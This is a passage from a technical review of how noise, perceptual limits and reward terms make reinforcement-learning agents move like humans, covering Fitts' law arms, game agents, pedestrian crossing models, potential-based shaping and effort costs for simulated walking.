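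If the error were the same size for every force, the result would reverse, because the faster movement would give errors less time to build up. The typical miss would shrink by almost two thirds, and an agent rewarded for accuracy would move as fast as it could. With signal-dependent noise, an agent that must hit a target has to trade speed for accuracy.

People make the same trade, and Fitts' law describes it:

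T = a + b log₂(2D/W)

Here T is the movement time, D is the distance to the centre of the target and W is the target's width. The constants a and b depend on the person and the task.

Fischer and colleagues credit Crossman and Goodeve with one explanation for the logarithm, which is that the hand approaches the target in a series of submovements. Each submovement takes the same time and has an error proportional to its speed. Suppose each one takes 0.2 seconds and leaves a quarter of the remaining distance. The first target is 32 centimetres away and 4 centimetres wide, so the hand must get within 2 centimetres of the centre. Two submovements reduce the distance from 32 to 8 to 2. The second target is equally far away but 1 centimetre wide, so the hand needs a third submovement to get from 2 to 0.5. If the hand also takes 0.1 seconds to start moving, the total times are 0.5 and 0.7 seconds.

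The formula gives the same answers with a = 0.1 and b = 0.1, because log₂(64/4) = 4 and log₂(64/1) = 6. Halving a target's width or doubling its distance adds 0.1 seconds.

### An arm trained only to be quick

Fischer and colleagues tested whether noise and an incentive to be quick are enough to make a realistic arm move like a person's. They followed an argument by Harris and Wolpert (1998) that the nervous system has no obvious reason to minimise quantities such as jerkiness, and may not be able to compute them. Speed and accuracy are useful in themselves, and smooth movement could result from pursuing them.

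Their simulated arm has the bones and joints of a published medical model, with seven independent ways of moving from shoulder to wrist. To keep training feasible, they replaced the individual muscles with one simplified actuator for each way of moving. The agent's command a, between −1 and 1, reaches the actuator as

c = (1 + η)a + ε

where η and ε are random numbers with standard deviations of 0.103 and 0.185. The first makes the noise grow with the command, and the second is always present.

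The reward was −1 for every 10 milliseconds until the fingertip reached the target, with no penalty for effort and no guidance term. This reward doesn't show an untrained agent which movements help, so training started with targets 60 centimetres across, which the arm could hit by accident. The targets shrank by a centimetre whenever the arm succeeded in more than 90% of test attempts and grew by a centimetre whenever it succeeded in fewer than 70%. They ended up less than 2 centimetres across.

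The trained arm then made 6,500 movements between targets of different sizes and distances, and all of them succeeded. The median movement time rose in an almost perfect straight line with difficulty, as Fitts' law predicts (R² = 0.9986, where 1 is a perfect fit). Difficulty was calculated with a common variant of the formula, log₂(D/W + 1), where D is the distance to the target and W is its width. The fingertip's speed followed a smooth bell-shaped curve, like a human hand's, and the fingertip made small corrections near the end of the movement.

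They also checked the two-thirds power law, which describes how people slow down in curves when they draw. It is usually written

v = kρ^(1−β), with β ≈ 2/3

where v is the speed of the hand and ρ is the radius of the curve at that point. Speed therefore rises with the cube root of the radius. The arm had to trace an ellipse 15 centimetres wide and 6 high. The radius of curvature is about 15.6 times larger in the middle of the long sides than at the ends, so the hand should move 2.5 times faster there. The simulated arm gave β = 0.65, close to two thirds. The fit was looser than for Fitts' law (R² = 0.71), and the arm flattened part of the ellipse.

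The experiment shows that an effort cost isn't necessary for either pattern. It is weaker evidence that signal-dependent noise is the cause. The constant noise in the experiment is larger than the signal-dependent noise, and the total noise grows by only 14% between no command and a full one. The paper also reports no comparison with a noise-free arm, so the patterns could come partly from the arm's weight and limited strength.

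Fischer and colleagues gave the agent exact and immediate knowledge of its arm and the target. Later simulations restrict what the agent knows. Selder and colleagues describe User-in-the-Box, a framework in which a simulated user perceives the world through vision and the felt position of its body. They also report that training the most advanced muscle models after a single design change takes 12 to 72 hours, so a designer can try only a few combinations of limits.

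### Limits in a video game

Limits can also change how people perceive an agent. *Autonomous Generation of Human-like Behaviors of Video-Game Agents using Biological Constraints* (Katayose, 2016) reports on experiments that Katayose, Fujii and others began publishing in 2013. They used a copy of a Super Mario game, in which a character runs to the right and jumps over enemies and holes. They hypothesised that people call behaviour human when it has adapted to biological limits.

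One agent used Q-learning, which estimates the return of each action in each state by trial and error. It received noisy positions that were several hundred milliseconds old. It also received a small penalty for each change of key, to imitate tired fingers, and it tried new actions more often in places where it kept failing. A second agent planned its path with a search method called A*. It had the same noise and delay, but instead of a penalty for changing keys, it had a fixed limit that prevented it from changing them in quick succession.

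Twenty people compared pairs of clips, each about ten seconds long. On the resulting scale of human-likeness, the Q-learning agent scored 0.66 with the limits and 0.29 without them, but the difference was not statistically significant. The difference was significant for the A* agent. The limited Q-learning agent also scored higher than all three human players, and its lead over the beginner and the expert was significant. Viewers thought it flinched and jumped higher than it needed to, although nobody had programmed either habit.

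These scores measure how human a player seems in one short clip, since real people can't actually be less human than a program. That impression may depend on skill. In a follow-up with clips from another game, Katayose's group found that viewers were less sure a person was playing when the play was expert. Limits may make an agent look human only because they make it play worse.

Morita and Hosobe provide some evidence against this in *Video Game Agents with Human-like Behavior using the Deep Q-Network*. They repeated the experiment with Q-learning and with a deep Q-network, which estimates returns with a neural network and plays much better. The deep agent still looked mechanical even with noise, delay and tiredness, so they added "confusion", which increased the noise and delay whenever many objects surrounded the character. Ten people rated one clip of each player on a scale from 1 to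 7.

| Player | Human-likeness | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, no limits | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| Q-learning, three limits | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Q-learning, three limits and confusion | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Deep Q-network, no limits | 1.7 | 5.9 |
| Deep Q-network, three limits | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| Deep Q-network, three limits and confusion | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| Person | 5.4 | 3.8 |

The Q-learning agent without limits seemed about as skilled as the person but far less human, so mediocre play is not enough to seem human. Adding the three limits raised the agent's human-likeness rating by 1.7 points and lowered its skill rating by 0.3. With ten raters, the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

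Ho and colleagues object that some of these limits need information from inside the game, such as exact positions, which is awkward for agents that learn from the screen. Morita and Hosobe's deep agent avoids the problem by adding the noise to the image.

### Crossing a road with imperfect eyes

Computational rationality is a research programme based on the idea that people do the best they can within their limits. The researcher specifies the task, the limits and what the person wants, and reinforcement learning finds the best policy within those limits. If the policy matches human behaviour, the specified limits and wants are a possible explanation for that behaviour. The training doesn't have to resemble the way people learn. Jokinen and colleagues have applied the approach to drivers who do a second task at the wheel, and Selder and colleagues mention simulations of touchscreen typing.

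*Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making* (Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2024) applied it to crossing a road. In an earlier experiment, 20 people in virtual reality had watched a car approach at about 25 or 50 kilometres an hour and pressed a button when they felt safe to cross. The car kept its speed in some trials and braked to a stop in others. Each person saw 14 situations, making 280 trials in total.

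People crossed more readily when the car would take longer to arrive. When two cars would arrive at the same moment, people crossed more readily in front of the faster one, a tendency researchers had described as a bias. When a nearby car was braking, people crossed earlier if it was slow or if it was going to stop further away.

The simulated pedestrian estimates a car's distance from how far below the horizon it appears. For an eye height h, a distance d and a small angular error σ, the error in distance is roughly σd²/h, so it grows with the square of the distance. For eyes 1.6 metres above the ground and an error of 0.01 radians (about half a degree), the estimate is typically off by 1.6 metres at a distance of 16 metres and by 6.4 metres at 32. A Kalman filter then combines these noisy readings over time into the best available estimate of the car's position and speed. The pedestrian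 also starts walking about 0.6 seconds after deciding to.

The agent received 20 for crossing, −20 for a collision and a very small penalty for waiting. Some versions also had a penalty for looming, the discomfort of seeing something grow rapidly as it approaches. This penalty reflects the pedestrian's preferences, so it belongs to the reward, not the limits.

With perfect sight and no looming penalty, the agent set off as soon as it was safe, and its average crossing times were off by 2.90 seconds. Noisy sight alone reduced the error to 1.30 seconds, and the looming penalty alone reduced it to 0.94. Combining them reduced it to 0.34 seconds, and only this version reproduced all four human patterns. Limited sight therefore accounted for much of the behaviour, but the designer still needed a reward term for what people dislike.

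Noisy sight produced the preference for crossing in front of faster cars. Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling human road crossing decisions as reward maximization with visual perception limitations*, had already found this in a simpler model without looming, and concluded that the supposed bias is a rational response to imperfect eyes. They suspect that the preference arises because arrival times are harder to estimate for slow cars, but they can't fully explain it. It may also come partly from how the 2023 model starts each trial, with a random error in the car's speed drawn from the same range for slow and fast cars. An error of 3 metres a second is 43% of the slow car's speed and 22% of the fast one's.

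They also trained a single policy to represent differences between people. It receives the noise level and the looming weight as inputs, so it can act like a pedestrian with good or poor sight without further training.

### Can the right limits excuse any behaviour?

A critic could object that enough freely chosen limits can make any behaviour optimal. Walking into pillars is optimal for an agent that can't see them, and spinning on the spot is optimal for one that sees only a narrow strip ahead and forgets everything within a second. A limit chosen to produce a habit doesn't explain that habit, and is no more likely than a hand-written penalty to work in other settings.

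This objection applies to "confusion" in the Mario agent. Morita and Hosobe added it after seeing that the agent dealt too easily with crowds of enemies, but nobody had measured how much a crowd slows a human player. Confusion raised the deep agent's rating but lowered the Q-learning agent's.

The usual reply is that researchers should measure limits independently and then hold them fixed. Fischer and colleagues did this for noise, taking both noise levels from an earlier study of human movement. They were less strict about strength. They recorded one person doing the same pointing task and used the largest forces in that recording as the arm's maximum. People don't necessarily use their full strength to point, so this limit may have built a human pace into the arm, but it did not build in the straight-line relation between time and difficulty.

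Wang and colleagues fixed the form of the visual noise in advance, based on how eyes work, but fitted its size and the weight of the looming penalty to the same trials they used to score the model. Even so, the model could not have matched just any behaviour. Using the same two fitted values for all 20 people gave an error of 0.36 seconds, almost as low as the 0.34 seconds from fitting both values to each person. The looming penalty alone could not have produced the preference for faster cars, because two cars with the same arrival time and constant speeds incur the same penalty.

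The fitted noise level may still not describe anyone's eyesight. In the combined model, more noise made the pedestrian cross slightly earlier on average, although a pedestrian with poor sight might be expected to wait. The fitted value could be making up for something the model leaves out.

This matters less to a designer who only needs an agent for the same kind of road and can treat a fitted limit like a reward weight tuned to human records. If the agent must also cross at night or in front of lorries, where this matters more, the designer could ask people to judge the distance of parked cars, set the noise from their errors, and check whether the crossing times still match.

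## Rewarding the task itself

An agent with human limits still needs a reward for doing the task, usually a task bonus plus a guidance term. Neither term describes human movement, but both affect how the agent moves, and a poor choice of either can make it move strangely even before the designer adds anything else.

### A simulated arm with three reward terms

The most systematic evidence comes from Selder and colleagues, who released 517 trained policies. More than 450 of them control a simulated arm with 26 muscles in three tasks. In the button task, a display shows one of four colours, and the agent has four seconds to press the matching button. In the pointing task, it must hold its fingertip inside a virtual sphere for half a second. In the tracking task, it follows a moving sphere for ten seconds.

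The reward at each step is

r = w₁ × bonus − w₂ × distance − w₃ × effort

The bonus is 1 if the agent has reached its goal and 0 otherwise. The distance term grows with the gap between fingertip and target, and the effort term measures something like the size of the muscle commands. The designer chooses the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃. The table shows what the agents learned from each combination of terms.

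| Terms | Buttons | Pointing | Tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus | Mostly pressed one of the four buttons | Reached only targets near the starting position | Followed the sphere accurately |
| Distance | Touched the correct button from the side | Hovered at the edge of the sphere | Stayed close but trembled |
| Bonus and distance | Near-perfect success | At least 90% success | Stayed close but sometimes slipped out |
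| Bonus and effort | No movement | No movement | Accurate with three measures of effort, no movement with a fourth |
| Distance and effort | Touched buttons from the side or stopped short | Hovered or stopped short | Mostly closer than with a bonus added |
| All three | At least 96% success with the best distance formula | Success with most formulas | Usually close, often to one side |

With a bonus alone, the agent has nothing to learn from until it succeeds by accident. An untrained arm moves mostly at random, so it probably hits only targets near its hand. Raising the bonus didn't help in the button task. Tracking is different because the agent earns the bonus at every step inside the sphere, and Selder and colleagues suggest that such a frequent bonus also acts as guidance.

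Adding an effort penalty without guidance makes the problem worse. Suppose that waving the arm incurs a penalty of 0.1 per attempt and earns a bonus of 8 once in a thousand attempts. The bonus then averages only 0.008 per attempt, so the agent does better by keeping still and never gets the practice that would make moving worthwhile. For the buttons, the researchers combined the bonus with only one of their four effort measures. They assumed that an effort penalty alone would produce no movement and trained no agents on it.

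If the reward depends only on distance, a fingertip resting against the side of the button is already as close as it can get, so pressing the button adds no reward. Pressing also starts the next trial, which brings a new target and a new distance penalty.

With both the bonus and the distance term, the agent presses the buttons, but not always in a human way. With two of the three distance formulas, it pressed the red button with the base of its index finger or the back of its hand, and often needed several attempts. In the tracking task, the formula affected whether the finger stayed to the left or the right of the sphere.

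The formulas differ in how much they reward the same movement at different distances from the target. One uses the distance d in metres, another uses d², and the third uses (1 − e^(−10d))/10. Moving from 50 to 48 centimetres away improves the reward per step by 0.02 under the first two formulas but by only 0.00015 under the exponential one. Moving from 2 centimetres to contact improves it by 0.02 with plain distance, 0.018 with the exponential formula and 0.0004 with the squared one. The small improvement near the target may explain why agents with the squared formula took much longer to press the buttons. The small improvement far from the target may explain why some agents with the exponential formula and an effort cost kept the arm outstretched and never reached the target. Plain distance gave the highest success rates in the button task when the reward had all three terms.

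### How much the weights matter

For the button task, Selder and colleagues used the exponential formula and started with weights of 1 for distance, 1 for effort and 8 for the bonus. They then changed one weight at a time.

Bonus weights of 0 and 0.25 gave low success rates, because the agent approached the button without pressing it. At weights from 0.5 to 100, agents without an effort cost succeeded every time, but larger bonuses slowed learning. Training took 12 million steps at a weight of 8 and 24 million at 100.

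Discounting may explain why a small bonus fails. Suppose the agent incurs 0.6 in distance penalties on the way to the next button, and can delay them by 70 steps by waiting beside the current one. With a discount factor of 0.99, the delay halves the penalties, a gain of 0.3. The agent then gains more from waiting than from a bonus of 0.25, but less than from a bonus of 0.5.

In tracking, where the agent can earn the bonus at every step, a weight of 8 made the agent less accurate than weights of 1 or below.

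Without an effort cost, varying the distance weight over a hundredfold range had little effect on success, but at low weights the agent tapped buttons with the back of its hand. With an effort cost, a low distance weight could make the arm fail altogether.

Effort weights of 2 or more tended to reduce success, depending on the measure of effort. Above 10, agents with three of the four measures either failed the button task or pressed only the nearest button. The exception was a penalty on the squared muscle commands, which worked over the widest range of weights. Weights below 0.2 could leave odd movements uncorrected. Removing the effort penalty did not make the arm consistently faster.

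### A procedure for writing the task reward

Selder and colleagues turned these results into five guidelines, which they recommend following in order:

1. Add a guidance term, such as a penalty on distance to the target.
2. Add a task bonus for completing the task.
3. Adjust the bonus weight. If the bonus ends the trial, raise the weight when the agent reaches the target but doesn't finish, and lower it when training takes too long. If the agent can earn the bonus repeatedly, keep the weight low and adjust it for accuracy.
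4. Train without an effort cost first, and add one only if the movement is unstable, for example if the arm trembles.
5. Balance distance against effort. If the agent doesn't approach the target, lower the effort weight or raise the distance weight. If the movement is unstable, do the opposite.

They tested the procedure on two further tasks. In the first, an agent typed on a keyboard. Each correct key press ended the episode, so they chose a large bonus weight of 30. After two million training steps, the agent had a character error rate of at most 10%. Earlier work had needed five million steps and two-stage training to get below 10%. With only the bonus or only the distance term, the error rate was above 75%, and the distance-only agent sometimes tried to press keys from underneath.

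In the second task, the agent had to push a joystick to park a toy car in a marked area. This takes two stages, so the reward had one term for the distance from finger to joystick and another for the distance from car to parking area. The bonus weight was only 1, because the agent could earn the bonus for as long as the car stayed in the area. Agents with both the distance terms and the bonus succeeded in 100% of attempts, compared with 40% for distance alone and 0% for the bonus alone. Each figure comes from only ten attempts per agent, but the differences are large. An extra bonus for touching the joystick kept success at 100% and made the car move slightly faster.

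These results are good evidence about task success but much weaker evidence about human-likeness. The researchers judged plausibility largely by watching videos, which they describe as prone to subjectivity. Their numerical measures were mainly success, time and distance, and an agent that pressed every button with the back of its hand could score perfectly on all three. They trained most combinations without a distance term only once, so some details of those results may be due to chance. All the tasks are simple arm movements that need little planning, and the model has no movable fingers, head or eyes. The advice to leave out effort at first makes sense for getting the task done, but the results don't show that human-like movement needs no effort cost.

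### Guidance that leaves the best policy unchanged

A distance penalty also encourages haste, because the agent incurs it at every step until it arrives. Suppose the agent that starts five metres from a door is penalised 0.01 per metre at each step. Walking there in 24 equal steps incurs a total penalty of 0.58, while hurling itself there in 10 incurs only 0.23. The penalty, though meant as guidance, therefore gives the agent another incentive not to walk.

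In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a form of guidance without this side effect, called potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), which is a number that usually rises as the agent gets closer to the goal. Each step from s to the next state s′ then earns an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potentials cancel over an episode. Arriving in a state adds its potential to the return, and leaving it on the next step subtracts the same amount, once both are discounted. After T steps, only the two ends remain:

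F₀ + γF₁ + … + γᵀ⁻¹F_(T−1) = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero wherever an episode can end, the total shaping reward is −Φ(s₀). This depends only on the starting state, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stress that this guarantee requires the potential to be zero at the end of an episode. Otherwise, the total could also depend on how the episode ends.

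Suppose there are three states, Far, Near and Door, with potentials of −2, −1 and 0. The agent starts at Far and earns 10 for reaching Door, and the discount rate is 0.9. It can walk there through Near in two steps, or leap from Far to Door in one step, but the hard landing incurs a penalty of 1.5. It can also pace between Far and Near for ever.

Under shaping, the step from Far to Near earns 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1, and the step back earns 0.9 × (−2) + 1 = −0.8. The step from Near to Door earns 1, and the leap earns 2. The table compares these returns with those from two ordinary kinds of guidance: a penalty after each step equal to the remaining distance (1 at Near and 2 at Far), and a bonus of 3 for every move closer.

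| Behaviour | Task reward only | With distance penalty | With bonus for moving closer | With potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 9.0 | 8.0 | 14.7 | 11.0 |
| Leap | 8.5 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 10.5 |
| Pace for ever | 0 | −14.7 | 15.8 | 2.0 |

Walking is best under the task reward. The distance penalty makes leaping better than walking, because the walker is penalised for stopping at Near. The bonus for moving closer makes pacing better than walking, because the agent gets the bonus again on every lap and isn't penalised for moving back. Shaping adds exactly 2 to every return, so walking stays best by the same margin.

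Real agents have made the pacing mistake. In an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, an agent learned to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the 1999 paper).

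The distance term in the arm experiments is an ordinary penalty, so it has no such guarantee. It may still be harmless in a particular task, but Selder and colleagues acknowledge that only an experiment can show this. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. If the designer assumes nothing about the environment or the task reward, potential-based shaping is essentially the only extra per-step reward that is guaranteed to preserve the best policy (Bahrpeyma, 2026, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*). *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that even a bonus the agent can earn only once, such as one for first touching the joystick, can change which route is best.

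The guarantee also means that shaping cannot make the best policy more human-like. If pressing a button with the back of the hand earns as much reward as pressing it with a fingertip, the two will still be equally good after shaping. A term meant to make movement human-like has to change which policy is best, so the designer should add it as an ordinary reward or penalty and use shaping only to guide learning.

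### Shaping can still change what the agent learns

Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several standard algorithms, a learner with shaping makes the same updates as one that starts with the potentials as its estimates of future return. A good potential is therefore close to the return the agent can expect from each state. In Klassen's example of a grid, each step gives a reward of −1 and a move goes the intended way about 80% of the time. A suitable potential is minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8. In a task with several stages, the potential can also depend on how many stages the agent has finished. For the toy car, it could rise when the finger reaches the joystick and again as the car nears the parking area.

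A poor first guess can harm learning, even though it leaves the best policy unchanged. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents with a limited view to cross a small grid. On one map, a line of lava with a single gap lay between the start and the goal, and stepping into the lava ended the episode. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and another used the length of the shortest safe path. With the wider of two fields of view, the average success rate throughout training was 56% without shaping, 45% with the straight-line potential and 84% with the path-based one. Each figure is an average over ten runs, and the difference between 56% and 45% could easily be due to chance.

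They also tried a bonus for moving closer that was not potential-based. None of the 20 agents trained with it learned to reach the goal, and nearly all their attempts ended in loops.

With the straight-line potential, the share of early training episodes that ended in lava rose from 23% to 53%. The potential was negative everywhere except at the end of an episode, where it was zero, so any ending brought an immediate gain. Halfway to the goal, stepping into the lava earned about 0.5 from shaping, while the best step forwards earned about 0.12. Over a whole episode, both endings bring the same total from shaping and only the goal brings the task bonus, so the lava has no advantage, but an agent early in training has not yet learned this.

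Restricting the agent's view to make it more human can make learning harder. On a map with a wall instead of lava and a narrower view, 3 of 10 agents with the path-based potential never learned the task, while all 10 agents without shaping learned it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested whether the cause was a small reward that the potential gave for each step far from the goal. Reversing this reward did not solve the problem, and they did not identify the cause.

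### When the best reward differs from the goal

The shaping guarantee is of limited use if the agent can't find or carry out a good policy under the original reward. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents of this kind. They distinguished the designer's objective, which scores everything an agent does in its lifetime, from the reward the agent learns from. The optimal reward is the one whose resulting behaviour scores highest on the objective:

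r* = argmaxᵣ E[F(h)]

Here F is the objective, h is the history of an agent that learns from reward r, and E is the average over the environments the agent might face. The designer can always use the objective itself as the reward, so the optimal reward does at least as well and may do better.

In one experiment, an agent looked for worms at the ends of three short corridors. After it ate a worm, another appeared at one of the other two ends. The agent could see a worm only when standing on it, and it planned as if its current observation told it everything about the world. The objective was to eat as many worms as possible in 10,000 steps. An agent whose only reward was 1 for each worm eaten ate 1.09 on average, compared with 60.5 for an agent that moved at random. The first agent got stuck because it expected food where it had found food before.

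The best reward the researchers found led the agent to eat 408.7 worms. It gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to novelty. Novelty was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state, so an action repeated after 2 steps scores 0.5 and one repeated after 50 steps scores 0.98. The novelty term made the agent search the corridors systematically. Shaping could not have achieved this, because it would have preserved the optimal policy under the eating reward, and that policy got stuck.

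In another experiment, agents had to find and open boxes to get food, but the boxes were empty for the first half of each agent's life. When an agent was hungry, the best reward was highest in states where a box was just opening. The agents therefore practised opening boxes while they were still empty, and were ready when the food appeared.

An agent with noisy senses, slow reactions and a short memory is also a limited learner. If it has to search a room as a person would, a reward for looking where it hasn't looked recently may work better than a reward for finding the object, although Singh and colleagues measured only food eaten, not human-likeness. The designer should judge such a reward by the behaviour it produces, even if it looks nothing like the goal. That means training an agent with each candidate reward, so an exhaustive search is impractical for complex bodies. The box experiment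 compared 54,000 rewards. Comparing that many with a muscle-driven arm, at 12 hours of training each, would take one computer about 74 years.

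## Costs that make movement look human

A task reward leaves most of a movement unspecified, so the designer has to add costs whose total is lowest when the agent does the task in a human way. Researchers who study human movement have proposed such costs since the 1980s, each as a guess at what people minimise when they reach or walk.

### Five candidate costs

The best-known candidate is jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. A passenger feels it when a driver stamps on the brake. Flash and Hogan (1985) proposed that people reach in a way that minimises the total squared jerk of the hand:

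C = ∫₀ᵀ (d³x/dt³)² dt

where x is the hand's position and T is the duration of the reach. By the calculus of variations, the best path has a sixth derivative of zero, which makes x a polynomial of degree five. Let τ = t/T, so that τ runs from 0 to 1. The hand starts at x₀ with no speed and no acceleration, which rules out terms in τ and τ² and leaves

x = x₀ + D(aτ³ + bτ⁴ + cτ⁵)

At the end, the hand has covered the distance D and again has no speed and no acceleration. These three conditions give

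a + b + c = 1
3a + 4b + 5c = 0
6a + 12b + 20c = 0

The solution is a = 10, b = −15 and c = 6, so the minimum-jerk path is

x = x₀ + D(10τ³ − 15τ⁴ + 6τ⁵)

and the speed along it is

v = 30(D/T)τ²(1 − τ)²

Suppose the hand travels 0.3 metres in 0.6 seconds, a mean speed of 0.5 metres per second. After a quarter of the time, it has covered only 3 centimetres. It reaches its peak speed halfway, at 1.875 times the mean, or 0.94 metres per second, and then slows down as gradually as it sped up.

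This cost predicts the nearly straight path and bell-shaped speed profile of many human reaches. It doesn't match reaches to small targets, where people spend longer slowing down than speeding up. Because it depends only on the hand's motion, it also predicts the same path whether the hand is empty or pulling on a spring, and it doesn't determine the position of the elbow.

Jerk alone can't set the duration either. The best path over distance D in time T has a total squared jerk of 720D²/T⁵. Doubling the duration divides this by 32, so an agent penalised only for jerk would barely move. The designer has to fix the duration or penalise time as well. If the penalty is 1 per second plus k times the total squared jerk, the best duration satisfies T⁶ = 3600kD². With k = 0.000144, the 30-centimetre reach lasts 0.6 seconds and a reach of twice the distance lasts 0.76 seconds.

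Uno, Kawato and Suzuki (1989) proposed minimising the change in torque, the turning force at each joint, instead of the change in acceleration. Torque depends on the weight of the arm and on whatever the hand is pulling, so this cost can explain why some reaches curve gently and why a spring attached to the hand alters its path. But the cost does not depend on how a movement looks, so it does not explain a result from Wolpert, Ghahramani and Jordan (1995). When they distorted a display so that straight reaches looked curved, people changed their movements to make them look straighter.

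Harris and Wolpert instead proposed minimising end-point variance, the scatter in where the hand finishes. This can explain smooth reaches and Fitts' law, but it explains little about movements with no target to hit, such as most steps of a walk. In reinforcement learning, this cost needs no separate reward term if the body is noisy, as in the experiment by Fischer and colleagues.

Muscle effort is usually calculated by raising each muscle's activity to some power and adding the results. Suppose two similar muscles must supply a combined activity of 0.6, where 1 is a muscle's maximum. If the cost is plain activity, every split has the same cost. If the cost is activity cubed, it is 0.216 when one muscle works alone and 0.054 when the two share the work evenly. Effort costs can therefore explain how muscles share a load and why opposing muscles seldom pull against each other. *Deep reinforcement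 learning for modeling human locomotion control in neuromechanical simulation*, by Song, Kidziński and colleagues (2021), treats squared muscle activity, summed over time, as an approximation of fatigue.

Metabolic energy is an estimate of the fuel that muscles burn, based on their activity, size and speed of shortening. It can explain why people walk at the speed they do. Suppose a walker burns 2 + 1.4v² watts per kilogram at v metres per second. The energy per metre is then 2/v + 1.4v joules per kilogram, which is 4.2 at 0.6 metres per second, 3.3 at 1.2 and 3.8 at 2. Walking slowly uses more energy per metre because the body burns the constant 2 watts per kilogram for longer, while at high speeds the extra effort outweighs the time saved.

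Energy is a poorer guide to movements that people have not practised. Song and colleagues point out that people walk inefficiently when they first wear a powered leg brace and take days or weeks to find a gait that uses less energy. Minimising energy would therefore probably not predict their first steps. Su and Gutierrez-Farewik (2023) say in *Simulating human walking* that it is unclear whether people minimise energy or muscle activity even in ordinary walking.

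### A reward made of speed, effort and pain

Since no single cost explains every observation, rewards for whole-body movement usually combine several. The most thoroughly tested example comes from Schumacher, Geijtenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of natural and robust bipedal walking*, the journal version of their 2023 study of walking without demonstrations. The reward at each step is

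r = r_speed − c_effort − c_pain

The speed term is the task reward. For a forward speed of v metres per second, it is

r_speed = exp[−(v − 1.2)²] if v is below 1.2, and 1 otherwise

Standing still earns 0.24, half the target speed earns 0.70 and the full target speed earns 1. The researchers set the target at 1.2 metres per second because it is close to the speed at which people use the least energy per metre. The reward stays at 1 above the target, but in practice the effort cost kept the agent near it. The flat reward also made the other costs easier to reduce.

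The effort cost has three parts:

c_effort = α Σ a³ + w₁ × (average of (u − u′)²) + w₂ × (number of muscles with a above 0.15)

Here a is a muscle's activity, u is the command it receives and u′ is the command at the previous step. The first part penalises high activity steeply, so a muscle at half its maximum activity incurs 125 times the penalty of one at a tenth. The second penalises sudden changes of command, much as minimum torque change does for joints. The third counts the muscles that are noticeably active, because in human walking few muscles work hard while the leg swings forward. The researchers expected the first part to be enough to keep activity low in most muscles, but found they needed the count as well. They also capped every command at half its maximum.

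The pain cost has two parts:

c_pain = w₃ Σ L + w₄ × max(0, F/W − 1.2)

L is the torque that pushes a joint back when it goes past its limit, F is the total upward force from the ground and W is the body's weight. For a 70-kilogram body, the second penalty applies only when the upward force exceeds what is needed to support 84 kilograms. Both penalties are close to zero in normal walking, so they discourage harmful movements without specifying what a good one looks like.

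The first part penalises torque at the joint limit, so the agent gains no advantage from standing with its knee bent backwards. Standing on a knee bent the normal way takes constant work from the thigh muscles. In the simulator, as in a real knee, passive tissue pushes back when the joint bends the wrong way. An agent with only an effort cost can therefore push its knee past straight and let that tissue hold it up, which takes almost no muscle activity. This is reward exploitation, in which an agent scores well on the written reward in a way its designer did not intend.

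The starting position also affects the gait. The researchers began each attempt with a randomly chosen foot raised to prevent lopsided gaits. In *Learning Human-like Locomotion Based on Biological Actuation and Rewards*, Kim and Lee (2024) found that their agent learned to hop on both feet when it started with both on the ground, and learned to walk only when it started with one foot raised. They suspect that an untrained agent is more likely to discover a two-footed jump by chance than to lift a single leg.

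### Raising the effort weight gradually

The weight α on cubed activity was hard to set. A weight high enough to produce economical walking at the end of training stopped the agent from learning at the beginning. Schumacher and colleagues think that an untrained agent learns that relaxing its muscles immediately reduces the penalty before it finds any reward for walking, as happened with the simulated arm that learned to keep still. If the weight is always low, the agent learns to walk but wastes effort.

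Their solution was to let the agent's performance set the weight. The algorithm keeps a running average of the task return, which counts only the speed reward. It also keeps a success indicator, a number between 0 and 1 that rises while this average is above a threshold and falls while it is below. The weight starts at zero, and the algorithm repeats these steps after every episode:

1. Update the running average with the latest task return.
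2. If the average is above the threshold but the indicator is below 0.5, the agent has only recently started doing well. Leave the weight alone and make future changes smaller, by multiplying the step size by a number below 1.
3. If the average is above the threshold and the indicator is above 0.5, the agent has been doing well for some time. Raise the weight by one step.
4. If the average is below the threshold, lower the weight by one step.
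5. Move the indicator a little towards 1 if the average is above the threshold, and towards 0 if it is not.

Suppose the indicator starts at 0 and moves a tenth of the remaining distance each episode, and that step 2 multiplies the step size by 0.9. When the agent first passes the threshold, the step size shrinks to 48% of its original value over seven episodes before the weight starts to rise. If the extra effort cost then makes the agent fall over, the weight comes down again. A brief lapse has no further effect, because the indicator is still above 0.5 when the agent recovers. After a long lapse, the indicator has dropped below 0.5, so the next rise is slower.

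The journal version prints a plus sign in step 4, although its text describes a decrease. Schumacher and colleagues printed a minus sign there in 2023. The printed rule also sets no lower limit on the weight, so the weight would become negative and reward effort while the agent is still learning to stand. A working version presumably stops the weight at zero.

The learning algorithm reuses stored experience, so when the reward changes during training, rewards calculated with an old weight would mislead the agent. The researchers therefore stored the muscle activity and recalculated the effort cost each time the algorithm reused an experience.

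On simple bodies, the weight α rose quickly and the step size needed reducing only once or twice. On complex ones, the agent's walking collapsed many times before the steps became small enough, and α levelled off at a lower value. The four body models therefore used the same rule for setting α but ended up with different values, and only w₁ to w₄ were the same for all of them.

### How human the gaits were

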